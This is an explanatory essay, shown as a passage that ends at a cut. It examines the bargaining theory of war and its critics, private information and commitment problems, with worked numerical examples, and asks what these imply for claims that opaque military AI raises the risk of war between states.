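# Objections to private information as an explanation of war, and what they imply about AI

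## How hidden information is said to cause war, and why AI is said to make it worse

Researchers who study the causes of war try to explain why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides lives and money. One influential answer is that each government knows things about its own strength and determination that its rival does not, and has good reason to lie about them. This answer is part of the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to agree on how to divide something both sides want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the standard statement of it. Writers on military AI have since used the model to argue that AI raises the risk of war, because a state cannot easily see what a rival's AI can do. Their argument depends on a theory that has serious critics.

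### Why a settlement should beat war

Many historians don't find war especially puzzling. They think leaders often wanted the wars they began and thought the gamble was worth the losses. Fearon replied that this leaves the main question unanswered. Even a leader who expects to gain from a war would gain more by getting the same result without the losses of fighting, and both sides know in advance that they will suffer such losses.

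In Fearon's example, two states dispute $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, and war costs each of them $20. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. That figure is a state's reservation value, the least it will accept in a settlement rather than fight. Any split that gives each state more than $30 is better for both than war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. The two reservation values add up to $60, and the remaining $40 equals the states' combined cost of fighting.

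The same holds in general. Suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A lopsided balance of power shifts this range in the stronger state's favour but does not eliminate it. Lower costs of war narrow it.

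The result holds only if leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and can divide the prize. Fearon thought both conditions usually hold. Some disputes look indivisible, such as the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War, but governments can in principle add money or concessions on other issues to the deal. When they don't, he suspected that the cause was domestic politics more than the nature of the issue.

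Disagreement about who would win can hide the bargaining range. If each state in the example is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. But ignorance alone does not explain why they fight. Something must also stop the two governments from comparing what they know, which would let them discover the deals open to them and save the cost of a war.

### Private information and the reason to lie

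Fearon's explanation, the informational account, combines private information with incentives to misrepresent it. Each state knows things about its own strength, costs or resolve that its rival does not, and it has a reason to misrepresent them because a state that looks stronger or more willing to fight will get a better deal.

The $100 example can be extended, with illustrative figures, to show how hidden information can lead to war. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, as in Fearon's model, and B either accepts it or fights. War still costs A $20. It costs B $20 if B is tough and $40 if B is soft, and only B knows which it is. A tough B will settle for $30 and a soft B for $10, assuming a state accepts when the two options are equally good. A can therefore demand $70 and be sure of peace, or demand $90, which only a soft B will accept. If A thinks there is a three in four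 chance that B is soft, it expects an average of 0.75 × $90 + 0.25 × $30 = $75 from demanding $90, which is more than the certain $70. A therefore demands $90, and one time in four this leads to a war that the smaller demand would have avoided. If A had put the chance below two in three, it would have demanded $70 and there would have been no war, even though B's costs were hidden. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call this choice between a larger share and a smaller chance of war the risk-reward trade-off.

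A tough B cannot solve this problem just by saying that it is tough, because a soft B would say the same thing and would gain $20 if A believed it. Fearon proved that in his model, announcements that don't directly affect either side's payoff change neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war, provided A does not choose its demand at random. To be believed, a tough B has to do something a soft B would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops or publicly staking its leaders' reputation. These steps can cause the war they were meant to prevent.

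Fearon sees the pattern in the events of July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Russia would have sent the same message if it had been bluffing, and the warning made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

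States conceal strength as well as exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan's estimate was better because it had a superior intelligence service and knew its own reformed army. Historians mostly agree that the Japanese government would have compromised, so it had good reason to correct the Russian error. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

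Whether bargaining can guarantee peace depends on which fact is hidden. In the extended example, B hides only its cost of fighting. A tough B and a soft B would both accept an even split, and war comes because A makes the demand and asks for more than half. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if both sides know the balance of power, a mediator can always propose a division in proportion to strength that both will accept. If strength is hidden, there may be no division that every possible rival would accept. Strong states must get large shares, weak states will pose as strong to get them too, and only a risk of war attached to large claims deters them from pretending. In that case, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. The worry about AI is mainly about hidden strength, so it falls under this harder case.

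Fearon also described a second mechanism, the commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Suppose one state is growing stronger than its neighbour. It would promise to keep its future demands modest in return for peace now, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise, and no authority above states can enforce it. The neighbour may then begin a preventive war, a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It may do so even if it expects no future attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept to keep the peace. Neither side has private information in this example, and Robert Powell later gave a general condition under which fully informed states will fight for such reasons.

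### What the account takes for granted

Fearon treated each state as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of interests, so in his model whoever chooses war also suffers the losses. He remarked in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate, though clumsy, label for his subject. He believed that wars in which leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses were very important in practice, but he set this cause aside to find out what else could lead to war.

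The other assumption is that states' beliefs are right on average. A does not know what war would cost the particular B it faces, but it knows how such costs are distributed among rivals. In the extended example, A is wrong about B one time in four, but its estimate of the odds is correct, and over many crises its bold demands earn more than safe ones would. Now suppose that A still believes three rivals in four are soft when only one in two is. Its $90 demand brings war half the time and earns $60 on average, less than the $70 it could have had for certain. This is misperception, a belief about a rival that errs in a systematic direction given the available evidence. War still requires that B's costs be hidden, but A now loses money on the gamble and takes it only because its estimate is wrong.

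This assumption rests on the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of it. If so, rational governments can disagree about who would win only when they have different information. Fearon saw that national pride could also cause such disagreements, and that the complexity of war could lead analysts with the same information to different forecasts. He excluded both because neither fits the definition of full rationality, regardless of how often they occur.

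He reasoned that if private information about military strength mattered much, a leader who met unexpectedly firm resistance should conclude that the rival was stronger than it had seemed. He knew of no clear instance of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. He allowed that bounded rationality, meaning the limits on people's ability to think through complicated problems, might cause more disagreements about power than private information does. Anyone who applies the informational account to AI and military strength has to address that possibility.

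### The argument about AI

The term AI opacity covers both the difficulty rivals have in observing a state's AI and the difficulty its owner has in knowing what it can do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that advances made inside a small datacentre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. They also point out that a model may fail at a task when it has little computing power to reason with and succeed when it has more, which makes it hard for anyone, including the owner, to establish what the model can do. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that AI systems can do well in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change, and that the people who deploy autonomous systems may not understand what those systems will do.

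Only the rival's difficulty is clearly a matter of private information. If neither the owner nor the rival knows how well a system will fight, the two are equally ignorant, and by Harsanyi's argument they should form the same estimate and keep their bargaining range. The owner's ignorance can still do damage in other ways. A government cannot disclose what it does not know, its commanders may overrate a system that tested well, and the system may do something in a crisis that no commander wanted. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein's study of conflict between AI and humanity, makes a related distinction, listing the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities separately from that of interpreting AI systems.

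The argument that AI opacity raises the risk of war between states, in its informational form, has four premises:

1. AI makes military power harder for rivals to observe.
2. States have reason to hide or exaggerate that power.
3. Hidden power leads states to make mistaken demands.
4. Mistaken demands cause wars.

CNAS expects relative military capabilities to become harder to judge as military power moves from hardware into software. Chips and data centres remain visible but are poor guides to progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed far less infrastructure than leading American models and surprised senior US policymakers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* likewise argues that outsiders can estimate data-centre capacity but mostly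 cannot assess algorithms. DeepSeek's model was commercial, however, so the surprise it caused is not direct evidence that a military gap would also go unnoticed. CNAS also allows that AI tools for collecting and analysing intelligence could make military power far more transparent. Pruet and colleagues think both effects could occur at once, with AI exposing old secrets while the work done on AI stays hidden.

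The claim that states have reason to misrepresent their capabilities has firmer support. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a peacetime trade-off between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it to keep it effective in war. States do both; China, for example, long concealed new arms under a policy of "hide and bide" and later began displaying them, as War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* recounts. States may have more reason to hide military AI than to reveal it. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, observes that many plans for its use depend on speed, stealth and surprise, and that a state that reveals such a capability to threaten a rival gives that rival a chance to prepare. AI Frontiers argues that a state that fears sabotage of its AI projects will also want to look less advanced than it is.

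Lindsay also explains how AI could lead states to make mistaken demands. If both sides knew about a gain in power, the bargaining range would shift and the weaker side would concede more. But if AI adds power without reducing uncertainty, miscalculation becomes more likely. A state's resolve also becomes harder to judge when it attacks with machines, since its target cannot tell whether it chose them because they work best or because it cannot bear casualties. Still, Lindsay judges AI's net effect on the likelihood of war indeterminate, because AI can change power, costs, demands and uncertainty at the same time and in different directions.

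The claim that mistaken demands lead to war is the informational account itself, and no fact about AI can establish it. Someone could accept everything above about secrecy and software and still reject the conclusion on any of four grounds. Formal theorists object that private information and the incentive to misrepresent it are constant features of international politics, so they cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. Fearon accepted that this criticism has force. Other critics argue that broken promises matter more than hidden facts, and that states would still fight wars if they had no secrets. A third group draws on psychology and history to argue that leaders misjudge their rivals in systematic ways, which better information may do little to correct. Scholars of domestic politics point out that a war can benefit the people who choose it even when their state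 as a whole loses by it.

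## Formal theory: why the account cannot say which crises become wars

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that the informational account cannot distinguish crises that end in war from those that do not, and that this failure comes from the theory itself rather than from poor data. He placed the outbreak of war in the error term, the part of a statistical model that covers whatever the measured variables leave unexplained.

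He took private information to be the main explanation of war between rational states, partly because he expected commitment problems to cause few wars. But he questioned how much this account can explain and how researchers could test it.

### What states know and what they don't

If two states have a quarrel serious enough to fight over, and each hides its reservation value (the least it will accept), war still cannot follow every time. If it did, states that preferred a settlement would reveal themselves, and states that made only unacceptable demands would keep fighting wars they did not need. So the conditions Fearon described are necessary for private information to cause war, but not sufficient. War follows when a state underestimates its rival's reservation value and therefore demands too much. If it overestimates that value, it offers more than it had to and the rival accepts.

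The problem is then to explain why some states underestimate their rivals and others overestimate them. Gartzke argues that nothing systematic can explain this if states are rational. If states knew that they tended to underestimate rivals with new governments, for example, they would demand less from those rivals, and the tendency would disappear. A state's demand already takes into account everything the state knows about its rival and cannot depend on facts it does not know, so those facts are random with respect to its decision. Whether a crisis becomes a war therefore depends on something peculiar to that crisis, and a researcher who knows no more than the governments did cannot predict the outcome either.

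This reasoning depends on the account's assumption that states' beliefs are right on average. Gartzke compares a rational state to an archer who has learned to allow for the wind and the pull of the bow. The archer's aim is right on average, but each arrow still lands a little off, for reasons no one could have predicted.

He also uses poker as an example. If each player held the same cards in every round, everyone would soon know who would win, and there would be no point in betting. Betting requires hidden hands. Between two players with equally good cards, the one who bets is more optimistic than the one who folds. But that optimism cannot follow a regular pattern, because the other players would notice the pattern and take the optimist's money.

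Gartzke therefore predicted that crises meeting all the conditions for war would end in war about half the time. A higher rate would mean that states generally underestimate their rivals' resolve, and a lower rate would mean that they generally overestimate it. Any set of wars should then have a "shadow sample" of crises that looked the same beforehand but ended peacefully.

The prediction seemed to favour statistical research over historical research. A historian may trace a war to certain conditions, but there should be other crises in which the same conditions did not lead to war, and these would not refute the explanation. Case studies can show whether the necessary conditions were present, but not that they made war happen. Researchers could at least check a large sample that included peaceful crises against the figure of one half. Gartzke added that statistical studies that appear to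 predict war mostly predict peace, since they succeed by ruling out the many pairs of states that have no quarrel or no means of fighting.

### The mistake in the proof

The figure of one half came from a version of Fearon's $100 example. War still costs A $20, but B's cost is private, and A knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some limit *C*, which is at most $50. A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. War is worth $50 to B, minus B's cost, so B accepts any demand up to $50 plus that cost. Gartzke assumed that A would demand the most that a B with the average cost would accept, which is $50 + *C*/2. Half of all possible Bs have lower costs than the average, so they would fight.

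Four years later he published a correction with Damon Coletta. As Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, pointed out, A knows that a high demand may lead to war and that war would cost it $20, so it has reason to ask for less. If A demands *d*, where *d* is at least 50, the chance of war is (*d* − 50)/*C*. A gets $30 on average from a war and *d* from a settlement, so its expected payoff is

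*U*<sub>A</sub>(*d*) = [(*d* − 50)/*C*] × 30 + [1 − (*d* − 50)/*C*] × *d*.

Asking for one more dollar earns A a dollar from every B that still accepts. It also drives some Bs to fight, and with each of those A loses the difference between *d* and 30. These effects balance when

*d*\* = 40 + *C*/2, which makes the chance of war 1/2 − 10/*C*.

With *C* at $50, A demands $65 instead of $75 and the chance of war is 30%. With *C* at $40, the chance is 25%. At $20 it falls to zero, because A then demands an even split that every B accepts. It stays at zero for any smaller *C*.

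The correction weakens the original argument more than the change in the number suggests. For any cost *c*<sub>A</sub> of war to A, up to the value of *C*, the chance of war is 1/2 − *c*<sub>A</sub>/(2*C*). With *C* at $50, it is 40% if war would cost A $10, 30% if it would cost $20 and 10% if it would cost $40. Both states know A's cost, and A takes full account of it in choosing its demand. States may well do this with everything they know, as Gartzke argued, but what they know can still affect how often war occurs. A frequency other than one half also does not show that states hold mistaken beliefs. In the earlier example of the tough and soft rivals, A's beliefs were accurate and war occurred one time in four.

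The theory also loses its one clear prediction. Suppose a researcher collects a hundred crises that meet all the conditions and finds that thirty ended in war. To tell whether this confirms the model, the researcher would need to know what war would have cost the states making the demands, and how costs were distributed among their rivals. In the model these costs stand for resolve, which is very hard to measure. Coletta and Gartzke warn that even predicting whether a factor makes war more or less likely is unsafe. Democracies, for example, may find war more costly than other states do, and by the formula they should then fight less often when they make the demands. But if they also tend to face a different mix of rivals, the two effects could cancel out or reinforce each other. Large samples therefore lose much of the advantage the original article claimed for them, and rival explanations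 can fit the same record, a problem called observational equivalence.

The claim about single crises still holds. When *C* is $50, A fights every B whose cost is below $15 and settles with the rest. When A makes its demand, it cannot tell a B with a cost of $14 from one with a cost of $16, and neither can an outside observer with the same information. Historians may later learn more than A knew, but Gartzke thought this would help less than one might hope, because they would be tempted to infer a state's resolve from the fact that it fought, and then to explain the fighting by that resolve.

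He also thought the account might have a more modest use. Some pairs of states may be less uncertain about each other than others, or better at signalling their resolve without going to war, and such pairs should fight less often. On this view, the account may still explain why wars are more common in some circumstances than in others, even though it cannot identify which crises will end in war.

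### Whether more uncertainty means more war

The corrected formula appears to support this use, since the chance of war rises from zero to 30% as *C* rises from $20 to $50. But raising *C* also raises B's average cost from $10 to $25, so the example does not isolate the effect of uncertainty.

The following variant, which does not come from Coletta and Gartzke's article, keeps the average fixed. B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere within *s* dollars of $25, and everything else stays the same. A demand of *d* now leads to war with probability (*d* − 75 + *s*)/(2*s*), as long as that figure lies between zero and one. A's best demand is 52.5 + *s*/2, and the chance of war is

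3/4 − 45/(4*s*).

At *s* = 15, B's cost lies between $10 and $40. A demands $60, and there is no war. Smaller values of *s* also produce no war, because A makes the highest demand that every B will accept. At *s* = 20, A demands $62.50 and the chance of war is 19%. At *s* = 25, B's cost lies between zero and $50, and the chance of war is 30%, as in the corrected original.

Here more uncertainty raises the average risk of war, although no one can say which crises will end in one. To be sure of peace, A has to make a demand that even the toughest B it might face would accept. The most A can safely demand is $60 when *s* is 15, but only $50 when *s* is 25. As the safe demand falls, A becomes more willing to gamble on a higher one.

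### Other ways of bargaining

The calculation assumes that A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight. In a real crisis, no rule fixes who makes the offers, how many there can be, or whether a mediator takes part. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold whatever the procedure. They used a theorem called the revelation principle. By this theorem, if countries can reach an outcome in equilibrium under a complicated procedure, they can also reach it under a simple one in which each reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind can produce an outcome, no procedure can.

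When only the costs of war are private, their results confirm part of the pattern above. Under every procedure, a state fights at least as often when its costs are low as when they are high. This comparison varies a state's costs while holding uncertainty fixed, so it does not show whether more uncertainty leads to more war.

Hidden costs are less dangerous than the example suggests, because a mediator's even split would keep the peace just as well when *s* is 25 as when it is 15. The rising risk in the example therefore depends on A's power to set the terms as well as on B's secret. Fey and Ramsay also show that if costs can be as low as zero, any procedure that always avoids war must give tough and soft states the same share on average, because otherwise the soft ones would pretend to be tough. A tough state can therefore do better than a soft one only where there is some risk of war.

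A would probably want to keep that power. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel 2019) shows that when only one state has private information, every outcome of a wide class of procedures matches the outcome of some take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same risk of war and the same division of the prize. All the types of B that settle must get the same terms, since any type with worse terms would imitate one with better terms. The weaker types settle and the stronger ones fight, as they would after an ultimatum. If A could choose among these procedures, it could do no better than its best ultimatum. The mediator's even split is equivalent to a demand of $50, which A would not choose when *s* is 25.

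This makes the worked example less artificial than it looks, but the result does not apply if both sides have secrets, or if moves made during the bargaining can change the war itself, as a surprise attack would. The match with ultimatums also fails if chance events can cut the talks short.

Hidden strength is a harder problem, as the discussion of mediators in Baliga and Sjöström's survey indicated, and the amount of uncertainty matters under every procedure. Fey and Ramsay show that if the two states' combined costs of war fall below a certain threshold, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. In one of their examples, only B knows A's chance of winning, and A considers every value within some range equally likely. The threshold is then half the width of the range. For a $100 prize, it is $10 if A's chance lies between 40% and 60%, and $30 if it lies between 20% and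 80%. Two states with combined costs of $20 could therefore find a procedure that guaranteed peace in the first case but not in the second. The result shows that some risk of war must remain when uncertainty is great enough and the costs of war are low enough, but not how large that risk is.

All these results assume that a crisis ends either in a settlement or in war. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram 2023) adds options between the two, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and limited air strikes. In one of its examples, a challenger provokes a defender whose strength it does not know. A weak defender gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from a limited attack, while a strong one gets 0.2 from war and 0.3 from a limited attack. Both types get nothing if they give way. The weak defender therefore goes to war and the strong one chooses a limited attack, which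 reverses the usual pattern of stronger states being more likely to go to war.

Kenkel and Schram compare this with Israel's response to a nuclear reactor in Syria. Israel had a secret electronic means of disabling Syrian air defences, which would have been valuable in a war, but Israel used it to carry out a single air strike on the reactor. By contrast, a leader who privately expects a war to rally voters may therefore find sanctions and small strikes less attractive. Whether hidden strength is associated with war or with milder action depends on the kind of strength, and they regard that as an empirical question.

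The hidden fact may also be unrelated to fighting, such as which policy a rival wants. Bils and Spaniel (2017) model this case in *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* and find that the standard results no longer hold. In their model, announcements that require no sacrifice can bring about peace, whereas Fearon found that they made no difference when the secret was a state's willingness to fight.

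### When states have to find out their own strength

In the worked examples, B knows its own costs from the start. Real governments often have to find theirs out by holding exercises, testing weapons and trying to gauge how the public would react to a war. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), B can spend resources to learn privately what war would be worth to it before A makes its demand, and A does not know whether B has done so.

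In the worked variant with *s* at 20, B might start out as ignorant of its cost as A is. B would then expect war to be worth $25, so A could demand $75 and B would accept. But that demand gives B a strong reason to check its cost. Half the time, B would find that its cost is below average and that war is worth more than the $25 on offer, by $10 on average. Checking is therefore worth $5 to B. If checking costs more than $5, B stays ignorant, and there is no war because neither side knows anything the other doesn't.

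If checking is very cheap, B always does it, and A lowers its demand to $62.50 as before. At that demand, checking is worth only about $0.70. Between $0.70 and $5, neither demand can last. If B expected to face the lower demand it would not bother to check, and A would do better by going back to $75. But if B expected to face a demand of $75, it would check. In equilibrium A asks for something in between and B checks only some of the time. Applied to the $100 example, the formulas in the model give these results:

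| Cost of checking | How often B checks | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0.70 | Always | $62.50 | 19% |
| $2 | 80% of the time | $67.65 | 25% |
| Just under $5 | 62% of the time | Just under $75 | 31% |
| Above $5 | Never | $75 | None |

As checking gets harder, B does it less often and so has private information less often. Yet the risk of war rises until checking is no longer worthwhile, because A demands more, and this raises the risk by more than the drop in checking lowers it. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that, except in one borderline case, the risk in their model is highest when learning is moderately hard. They conclude that when states can choose how much to learn, a correlation between private information and war, or the lack of one, is hard to read as evidence for or against bargaining models.

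The example falls within what Gibilisco and colleagues call low uncertainty, where the range of B's possible payoffs from war is narrower than twice the two states' combined average costs. In such cases, more initial uncertainty never lowers the risk of war. When the range is wider, war can start because A sometimes makes a harsh demand meant for a B that has checked, and a B that has not checked rejects it. That B might have accepted had it discovered how weak it was, so learning prevents some wars. Gibilisco and colleagues show that greater uncertainty can in turn reduce the risk of war, provided that B's secret concerns only its own costs and checking is moderately costly.

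This exception has limited relevance to Fearon's puzzle. When only costs are uncertain, a range this wide must include some types of B that gain from fighting itself, and gain more than the war costs A. A and such a B have no settlement they would both prefer to war, so there is no failed bargain to explain.

If the secret concerns relative strength, the exception disappears, and more uncertainty never reduces the risk of war in the model. Gibilisco and colleagues point to Tchaouchev's historical work on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Early uncertainty about what cannons could do fuelled conflict, and battlefield demonstrations later reduced it by bringing states' beliefs closer together. They treat this as a possible test of their result, provided the arrival of cannons did make relative strength harder to judge.

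## Formal theory: wars that full information would not prevent

Most informational models of war assume that two states would settle if neither had private information. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that theorists who start from this assumption will miss the wars that states fight because they have learned enough about a rival to know that they would rather fight it than satisfy it.

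One of Powell's two objections concerns long wars, which are uncommon between states but common within them. If combatants fight to show how tough they are, each must stay unsure of the other's toughness for as long as the fighting lasts. Powell doubted that the uncertainty lasts that long. He cited Fearon's earlier observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually have an accurate picture of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve.

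The other complaint is that a fully informed state in these models always prefers appeasement to war. Suppose a dissatisfied state has a 70% chance of winning a $100 prize, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is worth 0.7 × $80 = $56 to that state, so it will settle for $56. Its rival then keeps $44, whereas fighting would earn it only 0.3 × $80 = $24. The $20 difference is what war would have destroyed, so it stays the same however large a concession the dissatisfied state requires.

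### Britain and Germany in the 1930s

Powell thought this gave a bizarre reading of some history. His main example was the approach of the Second World War. The British government was at first deeply unsure of Hitler's aims. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that absorbing Austria and the Sudeten Germans "may only be the first step in a German expansion eastwards", but he warned against rushing to that conclusion. Britain and France kept making larger concessions, hoping that one would satisfy Germany. An informational model describes this behaviour well. A state that does not know how much its rival wants can start with a small offer and raise it gradually, so that a rival with modest aims settles early for a small concession.

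Powell argued that the model does not extend to the outbreak of war. It would apply only if Britain had been willing to meet Hitler's demands and had offered too little because it did not know what they were. In his account, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British became more confident that they understood him and less willing to give him what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell concluded that the most Britain would concede, at least over the long run, was less than the least Hitler would accept.

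Powell took seriously the possibility that Germany was the uninformed side, and that Hitler went to war because he expected Britain to back down again. In May 1939 Hitler told his commanders that they must avoid confronting Poland and the West at the same time. In August he ordered the attack on Poland, then called it off less than four hours later after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On 31 August he still expected that Britain and France would not strike. Powell doubted that Hitler would have forced a crisis that year if he had known Britain would stand firm, because Hitler expected German strength to peak between 1943 and 1945.

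In Powell's view, Germany's uncertainty affected when the war came. The war itself depended on Hitler being willing to fight Britain at some point for a free hand in the East, and Powell thought he clearly was. In the summer of 1940, Hitler launched an air offensive and prepared an invasion because Britain was standing firm, so doubt about British resolve cannot explain the attack.

The events of 1940 are weaker evidence than Powell suggests. Germany had just defeated France, and Hitler's directive called England's military situation hopeless. Hitler was willing to attack an isolated Britain, but he might have avoided a war against Britain and France together if he had been certain of facing both. Britain's conduct is harder to reconcile with the standard models, in which a government concedes what it knows its rival will fight for.

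### When a shift in power rules out a settlement

A fully informed state can have good reason to refuse to make a concession that would harm it less than war if its rival cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Powell worked out how large a change in power has to be for this to happen.

Suppose two states share a prize that yields $100 every year. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield and give the rest to the winner. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.4, but from next year onward with probability 0.7. Both states are patient enough to care only about their long-run yearly income. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.6 × $80 = $48 a year and the rising state 0.4 × $80 = $32. Both would do better under a lasting peace that gave the declining state $55 and the rising state $45. But next year the rising state could expect 0.7 × $80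 = $56 from war, so it would no longer accept $45. The declining state would then get at most $44, so it does better to fight now for $48. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to reach only 0.6, it would later demand $48, leaving the declining state $52, and the peace would hold.

The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let each year's benefits be worth 1, let δ be the weight states give to next year's payoff relative to this year's, and let *V* be the present value of all the benefits, now and in the future. The rising state can secure *R* by fighting now and *R*′ by fighting next year, and the declining state can secure *D* by fighting now. To buy peace, the rising state can hand over everything this year. From next year on, it can credibly give away only what is left after it takes *R*′. The declining state fights if even this is not enough:

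*D* > 1 + δ(*V* − *R*′).

Because 1 + δ*V* equals *V*, this can be rearranged as

δ*R*′ − *R* > *V* − (*R* + *D*).

The left side measures how far power shifts between one year and the next. The right side is the surplus saved by peace, meaning the difference between all there is to divide and what the two states could secure by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus. If Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *L* is the share of value that war destroys, the condition for very patient states becomes

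Δ(1 − *L*) > *L*.

When war destroys a fifth of the value, any increase above 0.25 brings war. When it destroys a tenth, an increase of about 0.11 is enough. When it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 1. Impatient states can tolerate somewhat larger increases because they give more weight to a generous payment this year. If next year's income counts for only 90% of this year's, the threshold in the example rises from 0.25 to about 0.32.

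First-strike advantages fit the same condition. Suppose two equal states each have a 65% chance of winning if they attack first and a 35% chance if the other does. With *L* at 0.2, each expects 0.65 × $80 = $52 a year from attacking, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Neither state is growing, but one that keeps negotiating risks being struck first, which would lower its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If striking first adds *f* to a state's chance of winning and being struck first subtracts *f*, the shift is 2*f* and patient states fight when 2*f*(1 − *L*) > *L*.

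A similar problem arises when the disputed object is a source of military power, as Czechoslovakia was in 1938. Fearon had shown that if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, one state can keep making concessions and never find it worthwhile to fight. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, makes the rival much stronger. How large this jump in power must be depends on which state makes the offers. If the state giving up territory makes them, it keeps the savings from peace, which help make up for its loss of power, so patient states fight only if the jump exceeds *L*/(1 − *L*), or 0.25 in the example. If the state demanding territory makes the offers, a jump of any size can lead to war.

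Powell extended the argument to indivisible prizes. Two states that both want the same holy city could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances of winning a war, and avoid the losses of war. But the loser of the draw would have no reason to hand the city over. Fearon had listed indivisible prizes as a third rationalist explanation for war, alongside private information and commitment problems, but Powell counted them as commitment problems.

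### Commitment problems without a shift in power

A state may also fight because staying armed in peacetime is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that paying indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. He thought the government might then have to ask whether it had a duty to start a war at the best available moment. Powell's model compares the cost of war with the cost of staying armed. Leaving aside any advantage from attacking, at least one of two patient states prefers war if *L*, the share of resources a war would destroy, is smaller than the share they together spend on deterring each other. Two states that together spend 15% of their resources on deterrence could therefore fight a war that would destroy 10%. Both would be better off disarming, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

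In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) found another such problem in wars that a state expects to lose. Their opening case is the Tamil Tigers, who ran a breakaway state in Sri Lanka for more than two decades before the government defeated them. In the model, states differ in patience, and each holds part of the prize while the war lasts. Suppose the prize is worth $100 a year. A patient state has a 90% chance of eventual victory but holds only $10 of the $100 during the fighting, while its impatient rival holds $90. Fighting costs each of them $10 a year. Suppose also that, given the war's expected length, the patient state puts 80% of its weight on the years after the war and the impatient state only 20%. War is then worth the equivalent of $72 a year to the patient state and $66 to the impatient one, so no division of the $100 satisfies both.

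Instead of fighting, both states would prefer a deal in which the impatient state kept its $90 for as long as the war would have lasted and then gave most of it up peacefully. But when the date came, the impatient state would refuse to give it up, because it could keep it longer by fighting. Spaniel and colleagues found that this problem causes war only if the expected length of the fighting falls in a middle range. If the war is very short, the weaker side has little time to benefit from what it holds, and if the war never ends, the stronger side never gets what it is fighting for.

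### How fighting could solve the problem

A theory of why such wars begin should also explain why they end, and Gartzke doubted that commitment problems could do so. If a declining state attacks and cripples its rising neighbour, the neighbour is no longer a threat, but the attacker now has the growing advantage and cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. The commitment problem seems to remain, with the two states' roles reversed.

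If some later stage of the war removes the problem, and both states can foresee how the war will go, Gartzke saw no reason for them to wait before agreeing on the final terms. If they cannot foresee this, uncertainty keeps them from settling, and the explanation becomes a special case of the informational account. The only other possibility he saw was a problem that lasts until one side is physically unable to continue. A war over such a problem would have to be total, and states would know how destructive it would be, so they would avoid it in all but extreme situations.

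He also thought that states could often get around the problem by staking their reputations on a formal agreement, as allies do, or by paying the vulnerable side in advance. Powell's model limits the second remedy, since a rising state can hand over at most the current year's benefits in advance. Powell's condition supports part of Gartzke's conclusion, because more destructive wars require larger shifts in power. But it does not show that such shifts are rare, and Gartzke only asserted that these wars are rare.

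Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, agreed with Gartzke that a theory of war must explain how wars end, but did not accept his conclusion. They pointed out that 67 of the 104 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1991 ended without total victory, so a theory in which every war continues until one side wins totally would leave most wars unexplained. Their model represents war as a series of battles that consume resources. The states can negotiate before each battle, but either can accept a settlement and then launch a surprise attack.

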